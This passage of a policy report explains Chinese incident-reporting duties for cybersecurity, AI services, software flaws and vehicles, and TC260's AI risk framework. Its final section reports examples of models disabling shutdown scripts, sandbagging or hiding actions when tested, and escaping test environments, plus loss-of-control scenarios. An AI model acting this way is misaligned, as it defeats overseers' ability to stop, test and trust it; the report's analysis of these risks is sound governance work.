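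Together, the two stages' deadlines mean the national CAC should learn of a major incident within an hour and a half for critical infrastructure, three hours for a central state body and five hours for an ordinary company. The second-stage deadline does not apply to relatively major incidents. China Law Library's translation omits this restriction for provincial offices, but Mayer Brown, Latham & Watkins and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer include it.

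The start of the four hours is less certain. Latham & Watkins finds no explicit answer in the Measures and thinks they probably begin when the operator becomes aware of the incident, as in earlier CAC guidance. Zhong Lun counts from detection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer counts from when the operator identifies "a qualifying incident", which could be hours after detection if engineers need time to find out how many people a leak affected. A cautious company would count from when it first discovers the incident.

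Other rules can shorten the deadline or add recipients. In finance, for example, the central bank's reporting rules can reduce the deadline to one hour, according to *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* (2026), a note by the law firm Han Kun on responding to data security incidents. An operator that suspects a crime must also report it to the police. Article 4 requires this immediately, while an older regulation on computer systems, which Han Kun also cites, allows 24 hours.

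By comparison, the European Union's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data. Han Kun warns that multinationals often wait for approval from headquarters before reporting. The Chinese subsidiary may miss its deadline while headquarters is still deciding whether European law applies. The firm recommends that companies authorise their staff in China to report without waiting.

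Article 5 requires operators to use their contracts to oblige firms that provide cybersecurity or system maintenance to tell them promptly of any incident and help with the report. It isn't clear whether this covers the supplier of an AI model. If it doesn't, a company whose app calls another firm's model may learn of a breach at that firm only if their contract requires notice.

### How the rules changed from the draft

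The 2023 draft gave every operator one hour. Geopolitechs saw an American influence in it and pointed to a US law of March 2022 on incident reports from critical infrastructure. But the draft reached far beyond critical infrastructure, and the CAC relaxed most of its deadlines over the next 21 months:

| Step | 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| First report, critical infrastructure | 1 hour | 1 hour |
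| First report, central state bodies | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| First report, other operators | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Agency passes on a major critical infrastructure incident | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Agency passes on other major incidents | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Details missing from the first report | 24 hours | Promptly |
| Review report | 5 working days | 30 days |

The CAC also raised some thresholds. An incident now counts as relatively major if it disrupts the lives of 30% of a city's population, up from 10% in the draft. But the rules for critical infrastructure became stricter. Outages there count as relatively major or major after a much shorter time than in the draft, and the agencies have half as long to inform the national authorities. Overall, the changes made reporting more urgent for vital systems and gave ordinary companies, including most AI developers, more time to find out what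 had happened.

The sources conflict on whether the final measures set a 24-hour limit for supplying missing details. China Law Library's translation of the final Article 7 includes the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the CAC removed it, and Mayer Brown, Latham & Watkins and Zhong Lun describe a duty to supplement the report promptly, without giving a deadline in hours. The limit in the translation is probably left over from the draft.

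The final measures seem to omit Article 8 of the draft, under which contractors were to remind an operator of its duty to report and could go to the authorities themselves if the operator deliberately hid the incident. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still describes this as part of the regime, but it is missing from China Law Library's translation of the final text. A contractor could still report a serious incident, because Article 6 of the final text encourages any organisation or individual to do so.

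### What the reports contain

Under Article 7, the first report has eight parts:

1. The name of the organisation and basic information about the affected system.
2. The time, place, type and grade of the incident, the harm so far, and what the operator has done about it and with what effect. For ransomware, in which attackers lock up data and demand money, the operator also reports the amount, the method of payment and the payment date.
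3. How the incident is likely to develop and what further harm it could cause.
4. A preliminary analysis of the cause.
5. Leads for tracing the source, including possible attackers, the attack path (the route they took into the system) and the vulnerabilities they used.
6. Planned next steps and any request for help.
7. How the operator has preserved the scene, which for a computer system would mean evidence such as logs and affected machines.
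8. Any other information that it should report.

If the operator can't establish the cause, the effects or the likely course of events before the deadline, it may send only the first two parts and add the rest later. It also has to report important new findings as the investigation goes on.

The fifth part is the most useful to other potential victims. An attack path and a list of vulnerabilities could help another company or country block the same attack. They could also help an attacker if the operator has not yet fixed the vulnerabilities.

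Nothing in the list is specific to AI. An AI company would have to name the affected system, but not the model's version, the instructions it was following or its filing number. An official could ask for these under the eighth part. These details hardly matter for an attack on a database. But if an AI agent had deleted the database, a report could satisfy the first seven parts and still contain too little for anyone else to understand why the agent did it.

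The operator must submit the review report within 30 days after it has finished dealing with the incident, through the same channel as the first report. The review covers the cause, the emergency response, the harm, who was responsible, what the operator has corrected and what it has learned. It is probably more useful than the first report for preventing a repeat, because the operator often has to file the first report before anyone understands the incident.

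The Measures have no procedure for publishing either report or for sharing the lessons with other companies. Under Article 13, separate rules apply to incidents involving state secrets.

### Where companies send their reports

Article 9 requires the cyberspace authorities to set up channels for receiving reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists six: a telephone hotline (12387), a website, a WeChat account, a WeChat mini-program (a small app that runs inside WeChat), email and fax. Companies, other organisations and individuals can use any of them.

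CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre, has no formal role in the Measures. Article 4 does not list it as a recipient, and the law firms describe the six channels as the CAC's. But the centre works under the CAC and has the technical staff to analyse an attack path, so it probably sees many of the reports. Yan Hanbing, one of its deputy chief engineers, explained the new rules to the public. According to Zhong Lun, Yan linked them to increasingly frequent attacks on key Chinese institutions by "advanced persistent threat" groups, well-resourced hackers who stay inside a network for a long time and often work for governments. This suggests that the authorities wanted faster reports partly to detect foreign espionage, which would make them less willing to share the reports' contents abroad.

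### A leak at a chatbot company

Suppose the Guangzhou chatbot company from the earlier example has a data leak in March 2026. The company does not run critical infrastructure, so it reports to the cyberspace office of Guangdong province.

| Time | Event | What the Measures require |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | An engineer discovers that an outsider has copied user records | The company grades the incident and immediately informs the police of a suspected crime |
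| 2 March, 10:30 | A first count shows that the leak affects 1.2 million users | The incident is relatively major, so the company has to report it |
| 2 March, 13:00 | Four hours have passed since the discovery | Deadline for the first report to the provincial office |
| 3 March, 15:00 | The logs show that the attacker copied a second database, and the true number is 12 million | The incident is now major, and the company immediately reports the new figure |
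| 3 March, 15:20 | The provincial office receives the update | The office has one hour to inform the national CAC |
| 3 March, 16:20 | The hour ends | Deadline for the provincial office |
| 13 March | The company finishes dealing with the incident | The 30 days for the review report begin |
| 12 April | The 30 days end | Deadline for the review report |

On the most lenient reading of the deadline, the four hours would start at 10:30, when the company learned that the leak was large enough to report, and end at 14:30. But the company can't be sure that officials would accept this reading. At 13:00 it already has enough information for the first two parts of the report, and it can leave the attack path and the cause for later.

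The change from 1.2 million to 12 million matters mostly for the agencies, because it gives the provincial office a duty it did not have the day before. The company's deadline is the same for both grades and has already passed by 3 March. The company should make the update at once, but the Measures don't set a number of hours for it.

If the first count had been right, the national CAC would have heard about the leak by 14:00 on 2 March. Because of the mistake, it may not hear until 16:20 the next day, more than 26 hours later. The provincial office could pass on the first report sooner. Still, the grade depends on the company's early estimate, and early estimates of a leak are often too low. A company might also be tempted to give a low estimate deliberately.

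The company then has to decide what to tell its users. According to Han Kun, the law requires companies to inform people whose personal information has leaked, unless the company has taken measures that remove the risk. This exception would be hard to claim when an attacker already has the records. Han Kun describes the decision as one of the hardest for companies. An announcement can cause public anger, and if it comes before the report to the authorities, the regulator may also ask questions. A company that stays silent risks a heavier penalty if its users find out.

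### Penalties and leniency

Article 10 sets no fines of its own but refers to existing laws, as one would expect of a departmental measure. Under the revised Cybersecurity Law, the fine for failing to report can reach 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. Zhong Lun adds that a breach of the Measures may also violate the Personal Information Protection Law. The maximum fine under that law is 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, and regulators can also suspend a company's business or bar the people responsible from senior positions. The Personal Information Protection Law could therefore be the bigger risk for the Guangzhou company.

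If an operator reports an incident late, leaves things out, lies or hides the incident, and serious harm results, the operator and the individuals responsible face heavier penalties. Officials who fail to pass reports on are also liable.

A company that reports an incident late may receive only a warning and a correction order if nobody is harmed. The Beijing police's guidelines on penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, prescribe this for violations with no harmful consequences. They prescribe fines only when the operator ignores a correction order or when its neglect leads to a data leak or a system failure. The guidelines predate the recent amendment and cover the old version of the reporting duty, but the revised law still limits its larger fines to such cases.

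Article 11 offers leniency to operators that report. According to Zhong Lun, the authorities may reduce or waive the penalty if the operator took reasonable protective measures beforehand, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm, and reported on time.

The CAC changed two of these conditions after the draft. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, operators now have to report "in a timely manner" rather than "actively", and to have effectively reduced the harm rather than made their best efforts to do so. The firm thinks the first change strengthens the incentive to report quickly. The second change probably weakens it, because a company can't know in the first four hours whether its response will work. The Guangzhou company could secure its database on the first morning, report by noon and still fail the second condition, because someone else already has 12 million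 people's records.

Leniency is also discretionary, and the report gives the authorities evidence of what the company did wrong. A company with poor security, which would fail the first condition, has the least to gain from reporting. Its main reason to report is the heavier penalty it would face if officials discovered the incident another way.

### Old duties and new procedure

Mayer Brown argues that the Measures create no new substantive obligations, because the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law already required companies to report incidents. In its view, the Measures only standardise the reporting procedure, the deadlines and the content of reports.

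This is largely right as a matter of law. The duty comes from those three laws, so the Measures can't extend it to AI failures that the laws leave out. The Measures may even have narrowed the duty, because they now give companies a clear basis for not reporting general incidents.

Some parts do look new. Before the Measures, the general duty in the Cybersecurity Law did not require a company to put reporting clauses in its maintenance contracts or to write a review within 30 days. The larger practical change is that the duty to report is easier to enforce. When the duty had no deadline, threshold or fixed recipient, a company could almost always say that it was still investigating. With a four-hour limit, officials can compare two times to see whether the company was late. Mayer Brown itself advises companies to prepare report templates, keep inventories of their data and systems, and rehearse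 their response, which suggests that the Measures changed more than a little.

### The record since November 2025

As of early December 2026, 13 months after the Measures took effect, there were no known official figures on how many reports companies had made, how many fell into each grade or how many were late. There were also no known penalties that officials had publicly based on the Measures, so it is impossible to say whether companies are following the rules. A small number of reports could mean that serious incidents are rare or that companies are hiding them.

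The closest evidence is a selection of 2025 enforcement cases that Shanghai's cyberspace office published at the start of 2026. Han Kun notes that the first group involved companies that had neglected their security responsibilities and suffered leaks. The office penalised all of them. But Han Kun does not connect the cases to the Measures, which applied only in the last two months of 2025, and the penalties were for poor security rather than late reports. The cases show that a company with a leak has reason to fear the regulator, which could make it either more careful or more secretive.

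CNCERT/CC published statistics before the Measures. It helped to handle 75 incidents from 7 to 13 April 2025, 32 of them cross-border, according to its weekly bulletin, *网络安全信息与动态周报*. It gave priority to 26 complaints about counterfeiting, such as fake copies of real websites. These figures cover incidents that the centre worked on with cloud providers, domain registrars, app stores and foreign partners, so they can't serve as a baseline for compulsory reports. But they show that the centre can release totals without identifying the victims, and the CAC could do the same for reports under the Measures.

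The authorities have since gained another way to find incidents that companies don't report. Xinhua reported in August 2026 that the Ministry of Public Security had issued new rules for police inspections of network operators and companies that process data, in force since 1 October. The police can inspect online or on site to check whether a company is meeting its legal duties on cybersecurity. They can order corrections, send a formal warning letter or impose a penalty. An inspector who found traces of an old breach in a company's logs could ask why nobody had reported it.

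## Duties to report harmful AI output, accidents and software flaws

Separate rules cover harmful AI output, software flaws and accidents, which can be dangerous without causing a cybersecurity incident under the 2025 Measures. Providers of AI services report illegal content, such as a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb, to the cyberspace authorities and other regulators. Software makers report flaws, such as a security hole in a coding assistant, to the industry ministry, MIIT. Carmakers report defects and crashes, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, to the officials responsible for roads and product safety.

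### Illegal content and illegal use

Three sets of rules govern how providers of running AI services respond when they discover a problem: the synthetic-media rules, the 2023 Measures on generative AI, and the rules on companion services. The companion rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover chatbots and virtual characters that imitate a person and offer continuous emotional interaction.

| What the provider discovers | Rule | What it must do | Whom it must tell | Deadline |
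|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal or "undesirable" synthetic content | Synthetic-media rules, Article 10 | Deal with the content, keep records, act against the user | Cyberspace authorities and other competent departments | "Promptly" |
| Someone spreading false information with the service | Synthetic-media rules, Article 11 | Refute the information, keep records | Cyberspace authorities and other competent departments | None stated |
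| Illegal content from a generative AI service | 2023 Measures, Article 14 | Stop and remove the content, correct the model | Competent departments | None stated |
| A user breaking the law with generative AI | 2023 Measures, Article 14 | Warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records | Competent departments | None stated |
| A companion-service user at risk of suicide or suffering a major financial loss | Companion rules, Article 13 | Intervene and offer help | The user's guardian or emergency contact | "Promptly" |
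| A major safety risk in a companion service | Companion rules, Article 24 | Restrict or suspend the service, keep records | Nobody | None |

The synthetic-media rules are the broadest. They cover "undesirable" content, the term in Chinese internet regulation for content that is lawful but unwelcome, such as sensational gossip. According to the text on the State Council's website, Article 10 requires providers to check for such content in what users type and what the service produces, either with software or by hand, rather than just wait for complaints.

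The 2023 Measures cover only illegal content but require companies to do more about it. If the Guangzhou chatbot gave a user instructions for making a bomb, the company would have to delete the conversation, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and tell the authorities.

It is less clear whether the company would have to report a wrong medical dose. Article 4 of the 2023 Measures bans content such as incitement to subversion, pornography and "false and harmful information", and forbids harming other people's physical or mental health. A strict official could therefore call the answer illegal. But a separate clause of Article 4 only requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, so the company could reasonably argue that the dose was an ordinary error it did not have to report.

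Neither set of rules has a severity threshold. Read literally, they require a provider to report a single banned sentence in one private conversation as well as a model that produces such sentences for everyone. A popular service could find thousands of cases a day, especially if it counts answers that its filters caught. Companies probably report selectively, but the rules contain no criteria for deciding which cases to report.

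The rules also don't specify what a report must contain. A Chinese provider could arguably comply with Article 14 by reporting that it had found illegal content, removed it and retrained the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, is much more detailed. Its signatories have 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. They describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

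The institute counts Article 14 as an incident-reporting duty for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, but notes that the duty has no direct link to catastrophic events. Some companies have prepared for more than the law requires. Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about specific dangers, such as biological or cyber risks, and that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. A company with such a protocol could quickly warn officials about a dangerous model, but these rules would require it to do so only if the model had produced illegal content.

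### Companion services

The companion rules focus on chatbot users. When users register, the provider asks for their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user later shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. In a life-threatening situation, the company must also intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact. If a user said she planned to kill herself, for example, the company could comply with Article 13 by offering her help and calling her emergency contact, without informing any official.

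The company also doesn't have to notify the authorities when the service itself is unsafe. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises Article 24 as a duty to act and keep records. The CAC's December 2025 draft did require reporting, but in a different situation, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates as "major security risks involving users". The provider would have had to notify the authorities and restrict or end its service to those users.

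The draft would therefore mostly have given officials reports about troubled or dangerous people. Dropping the reporting duty protects users' privacy, but when the CAC rewrote the clause to cover unsafe services, it did not add a duty to report those either. The change fits a wider pattern that AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) found in the final rules, which removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, such as having a human employee take over conversations about suicide.

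Officials learn more from safety assessments. Under Article 22, a provider has to carry out an assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office when:

- it launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing one
- new technology significantly changes the service
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- a safety risk could affect national security, the public interest or similar interests

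The national or provincial authorities can also order an assessment. The provincial office shares the report with other departments and reviews such reports every year. This goes further than the generative AI filing, under which the company keeps any later assessments.

The assessment can include information about past incidents. It must cover how the company handles complaints and users in extreme situations, and how it has fixed major safety problems that it found itself or that officials pointed out. If an app has a serious failure in August and passes 100,000 monthly users in December, the authorities might therefore not learn of the failure until December.

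The fourth trigger comes closest to an incident report, but Article 22 sets no deadline for it. The CAC also narrowed it after the draft by removing risks to the rights and interests of individuals and organisations. A fault that endangers a few users may therefore not require a new assessment.

The 2023 Measures still apply to companion services, because the new rules supplement the existing ones. Article 8 of the companion rules bans content that encourages or glorifies suicide. A company that discovered such content would probably have to report it as illegal content under Article 14 of the 2023 Measures. But neither set of rules expressly requires the company to report that a user was hurt.

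Harm to the user affects the penalty. The draft contained no fines, but the final rules allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them. If a violation endangers people's lives or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. A company that has broken the rules therefore has some reason not to disclose an injury.

### AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) contains an English translation. Such opinions guide officials and often precede regulation, but they do not bind companies. The content rules are hard to apply to agents, because an agent can delete files or make unwanted payments without producing illegal content.

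The opinions treat agents differently depending on where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulators are to decide which uses are allowed, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and everyday entertainment, the opinions rely on self-assessment, "information reporting", platform rules and industry self-regulation. The opinions don't specify who would report what, to whom or how quickly. An office agent that deleted a company's customer records would probably fall under the lighter rules, however large the loss.

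Two other proposals, both still plans in May, could improve the flow of information about failures. Under the first, the government would explore ways to share warnings about the agent supply chain, which includes the models, interfaces and add-on tools that an agent depends on. Under the second, industry bodies would set up voluntary credit ratings that count against companies for concealing defects. Chinese cybersecurity authorities had already warned several times about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, but AI Safety in China describes those warnings as ad hoc.

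### Software flaws

A much stricter duty applies to security flaws in software. In July 2021 the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on vulnerabilities in "network products", which took effect that September. These products include hardware and software, according to the law firm Garrigues, and the rules apply to suppliers, network operators, and the platforms and individuals who look for flaws. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists them among China's current cybersecurity rules.

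A supplier that learns of a flaw in its product must verify it, assess the danger and send the details to MIIT's vulnerability-sharing platform within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The report includes the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics and likely effects. The supplier must also fix the flaw promptly, but a fix often takes longer than two days, so the ministry may have the details before any user is protected.

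MIIT's platform passes the information to CNCERT/CC and to a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security. The CAC has a coordinating role. MIIT supervises vulnerability management in general and in the telecommunications and internet industries in particular, according to Duan and Xie (2021) of the law firm Han Kun.

The two-day reporting deadline applies to the supplier of the affected product, so a foreign company that supplies software in China may have to report flaws in code that it sells worldwide. Article 6 only "encourages" other organisations and individuals to tell the supplier about flaws they find, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). Some English-language accounts make the duty sound broader than it is. For example, The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its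 cyber capabilities* (2022) says that the rules require a report on any vulnerability discovered in China.

In practice, the ministry has expected more than this from large Chinese companies. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool, and told its developers at the Apache Software Foundation. Although Alibaba Cloud was not the supplier of Log4j, Chinese media reported that MIIT then suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly informed the ministry.

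Article 9 of the rules also bars people and organisations who look for flaws from giving undisclosed ones to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's supplier. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American company's software may tell that company, but not an American government agency or another American company that uses the software.

The rules cover ordinary bugs in AI software, such as a flaw that lets one chatbot user read another's conversations. They apply less clearly to weaknesses in the model itself. A "jailbreak", for example, is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. It exploits learned behaviour, which engineers can't patch like a faulty line of code, and a supplier could argue that this behaviour is not a vulnerability in a network product.

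It is uncertain whether MIIT or another agency now runs a separate vulnerability database for AI models and agents. The 2021 rules don't depend on one, because a supplier can report a bug in an AI product through the existing platform. The May 2026 opinions still described sharing supply-chain warnings for agents as something to explore.

### The dispute over state hacking

A flaw that the supplier has not yet fixed is valuable to hackers, especially if it is a "zero-day", meaning the supplier doesn't know about it. Critics argue that the 2021 rules give Chinese intelligence agencies a steady supply of flaws to exploit before anyone can patch them.

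The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, conducts espionage using flaws submitted to the government. Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of hand* (2023) describes how this could happen. CNCERT/CC, which receives the reports from MIIT, shares vulnerability information with partner organisations, including an office of the Ministry of State Security. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* treats Cary and Del Rosso's findings as proof that state-sponsored hackers receive the flaws.

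There is also indirect evidence that hackers have used flaws reported under China's rules. In November 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and linked the increase to the first full year of the reporting rules. The Strategist concluded that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised". The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but the hackers could also have found the extra flaws themselves or bought them.

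Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, provide more direct evidence of official interest in such flaws. In chat records, employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied the records and called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. But these flaws came from a contest, so the files don't show what happens to suppliers' mandatory reports.

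One argument for the rules is that they help get flaws fixed, because suppliers must patch their products and a central platform can warn many users at once. The Cybersecurity Law also limits how officials use such information, although an intelligence agency might interpret those limits loosely. China is not the only country that collects zero-days. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report suggesting that the United States should strengthen its own supply of exploits, the tools that take advantage of flaws. China's system differs because it requires suppliers to hand over information about their own products.

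Chinese intelligence agencies very likely have access to at least some of the reported flaws. The evidence that they have used suppliers' reports in attacks is weaker and doesn't show how often they have done so. Even the possibility affects how companies behave, because a supplier that reports on time gives officials the details of an unpatched flaw. The supplier therefore has a reason to delay confirming the flaw until a fix is nearly ready.

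### Crashes and vehicle defects

Vehicle rules, unlike the rules for chatbots, require companies to report deaths and injuries. Road-testing rules from 2021 require a company that tests automated vehicles to inform the local or provincial authorities within 24 hours if a crash kills or seriously injures someone or destroys a vehicle. The company must also submit a full analysis of the accident and its cause within five working days after the police determine who was responsible.

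Cars already on sale, including those with driver-assistance features, also come under the recall system. A State Council regulation in force since 2013 requires a manufacturer that learns of a possible defect to investigate immediately and report its findings to the product-safety regulator. The manufacturer must recall the cars if it confirms a defect. Complaints about sudden braking could therefore lead to a report before anyone is hurt. A crash caused by the driver would not start this process, because there would be no suspected defect.

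In August 2026 MIIT announced China's first mandatory safety standard for more advanced driving systems, according to China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). It covers Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions but need a driver who can take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within a defined area or set of conditions. From 1 July 2027, manufacturers must test these systems in simulations, on closed courses and on real roads. Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

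These requirements mostly aim to prevent accidents, but the standard also makes manufacturers manage safety once the cars are on the road. This should give them better information when something goes wrong. The standard is arriving early in the technology's adoption, since China conditionally approved its first two Level 3 models only in 2025.

Vehicle crashes are easier to regulate than chatbot failures. A crash happens at a known time and place, the police usually attend, and investigators can examine the vehicle. A person who takes the wrong dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice may never mention the chatbot to a doctor, and the company that runs it may not find out that anyone was hurt.

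The difference also comes from the purpose of each set of rules. The content rules are meant to get illegal material off a service, and the vulnerability rules are meant to get flaws patched. The state may also use the reports for other purposes. Only the vehicle rules require a company to explain why someone was hurt, even if it has broken no law. The recall plan in the May 2026 opinions suggests regulators may take a similar approach to agents in sensitive sectors. To recall an agent, they would need to know which version had failed and why, but Article 14 of the 2023 Measures doesn't require a provider to report either.

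## TC260's guidance on classifying AI risks and responding to AI incidents

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published voluntary guidance on AI failures that the binding rules barely cover, such as a model that does not shut down when instructed to. Its AI Safety Governance Framework classifies AI risks and recommends measures against them. TC260 has issued a new edition every September since 2024. Its practice guide from September 2025 explains how generative AI providers should handle an incident and when they should tell the authorities.

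### How TC260 makes its guidance

The TC260 secretariat organises the drafting of practice guides and publishes them. In the preface to a January 2026 draft on AI applications, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, it describes the guides as technical documents that publicise cybersecurity standards and give practical advice on topics such as new laws or recent incidents.

The same preface lists 22 organisations that helped with the draft. They include CNCERT/CC, a technical centre of the CAC, data centres of the health, education and emergency management authorities, two state-owned banks, and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group. The companies that would follow the guidance helped draft it, alongside bodies that work for their regulators.

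TC260 develops the Framework in a similar way, under the CAC's guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre among the drafters of the latest edition, along with other research institutes and companies.

The public may have little time to comment on TC260's guidance. The committee accepted comments on the emergency response guide for two weeks, from 18 to 31 December 2024, and adopted the guide nine months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

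Some of this guidance later becomes a national standard. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on the safety of generative AI, which CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* identifies as the basis for the national standard on generative AI security. A draft of the standard followed in May 2024 and the final text in April 2025. The standard took effect in November 2025, 21 months after TC260 published the technical document.

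Standards can also start in industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, an industry association, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that associations can bring security firms and their customers together to write "group standards", which an association issues itself, and sometimes industry or national standards.

Regulators can also use a voluntary text directly. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared Framework 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. For example, if a company's AI agent deleted a customer's files, an official could ask why the company had not taken the recommended precautions. Wen was not announcing a policy, but state television published this explanation within two days of the Framework's release.

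### Three editions of the Framework

| Edition | Released | Main additions | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Risks within the technology and risks from its use | A possible future scenario |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Wider social risks, principles for grading risks, principles for trustworthy AI | A more detailed scenario and a new principle of prevention |
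| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate categories for AI agents and for robots, an appendix on agents | Reports of models that have already evaded control |

TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI. It was addressed to governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes. Framework 3.0 is still meant partly for foreign readers, since the document includes a full English version.

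Framework 2.0 kept the structure of the first edition but divided the risks more finely and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer thought the new edition showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

The passages on loss of control have changed the most. In 2024 TC260 treated it as a future possibility. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises the scenario as one in which a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of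 control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

By September 2026, TC260 was describing things that models had reportedly done. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 also warns that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and improve themselves. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control.

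Wen gives a simpler reason for the new edition. Since late 2025, large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent's mistakes can therefore have physical or financial consequences even if nobody acts on its advice.

### The three classes of risk

Framework 3.0 sorts risks by source. "Inherent" risks lie in the technology's models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. They include invented answers, biased decisions, poisoned training data (data that an attacker has altered to change a model's behaviour) and backdoors in software components.

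TC260 finds weaknesses in the safety mechanisms of both closed and open-source models. Outsiders can't easily audit a closed model, and its users can't adjust its rules. With an open-source model, users can remove or bypass the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. This limits what an incident report could achieve, because even if the developer learned of a dangerous flaw on the first day, flawed copies would remain in use.

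TC260's list of inherent risks also includes a political complaint that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. It doesn't name the United States, but the description fits US controls on AI chips. Few people outside China would classify such controls as an AI safety risk.

"Application" risks arise when people use or misuse AI. Framework 3.0 begins this class with three subjects:

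- **Agents.** An agent may have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its instructions, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or rely on corrupted memory.
- **Embodied AI, such as robots.** A robot may misread its surroundings or injure someone. In a warehouse or a group of vehicles, one machine's failure may spread to the others.
- **Cybersecurity.** AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex attacks with ordinary written instructions, while defences based on fixed rules fall behind. An agent with a legitimate task may also start an attack by itself.

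TC260 warns that attacks by agents could, in serious cases, cause widespread cybersecurity incidents without warning.

"Derivative" risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. The possibility that AI escapes human control belongs here too.

This classification is more useful for planning than for counting incidents. Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders the wrong drug because the model invented a product name and the hospital had let the agent place orders without approval. The invented name is an inherent risk, and the excessive permission is an application risk. Two hospitals could put the same kind of event in different classes, and neither class would show how badly a patient was hurt.

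### Models that resist shutdown, hide abilities or leave tests

Under inherent risks, TC260 includes "behaviour that deviates from expectations". To complete a task, a model may acquire system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive the people testing it or refuse a user's instructions. A text box gives three examples, which it attributes to industry reports:

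- After users told them to stop, some models continued their task, for instance by changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- To raise their test scores, models used flaws in the test environment to escape from it and break into real systems outside.

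TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable. That unreliability affects the official tests in China's filing system. If a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, even the unfiltered account that companies give officials may not show how the model behaves outside tests.

TC260 placed these examples among technical defects, next to invented answers, rather than with the more speculative risks at the end of the classification. Engineers might therefore treat them as faults to look for now. But the box does not give models, companies, dates or numbers of cases. It also relies on published reports, so it does not show that Chinese authorities collect such cases themselves.

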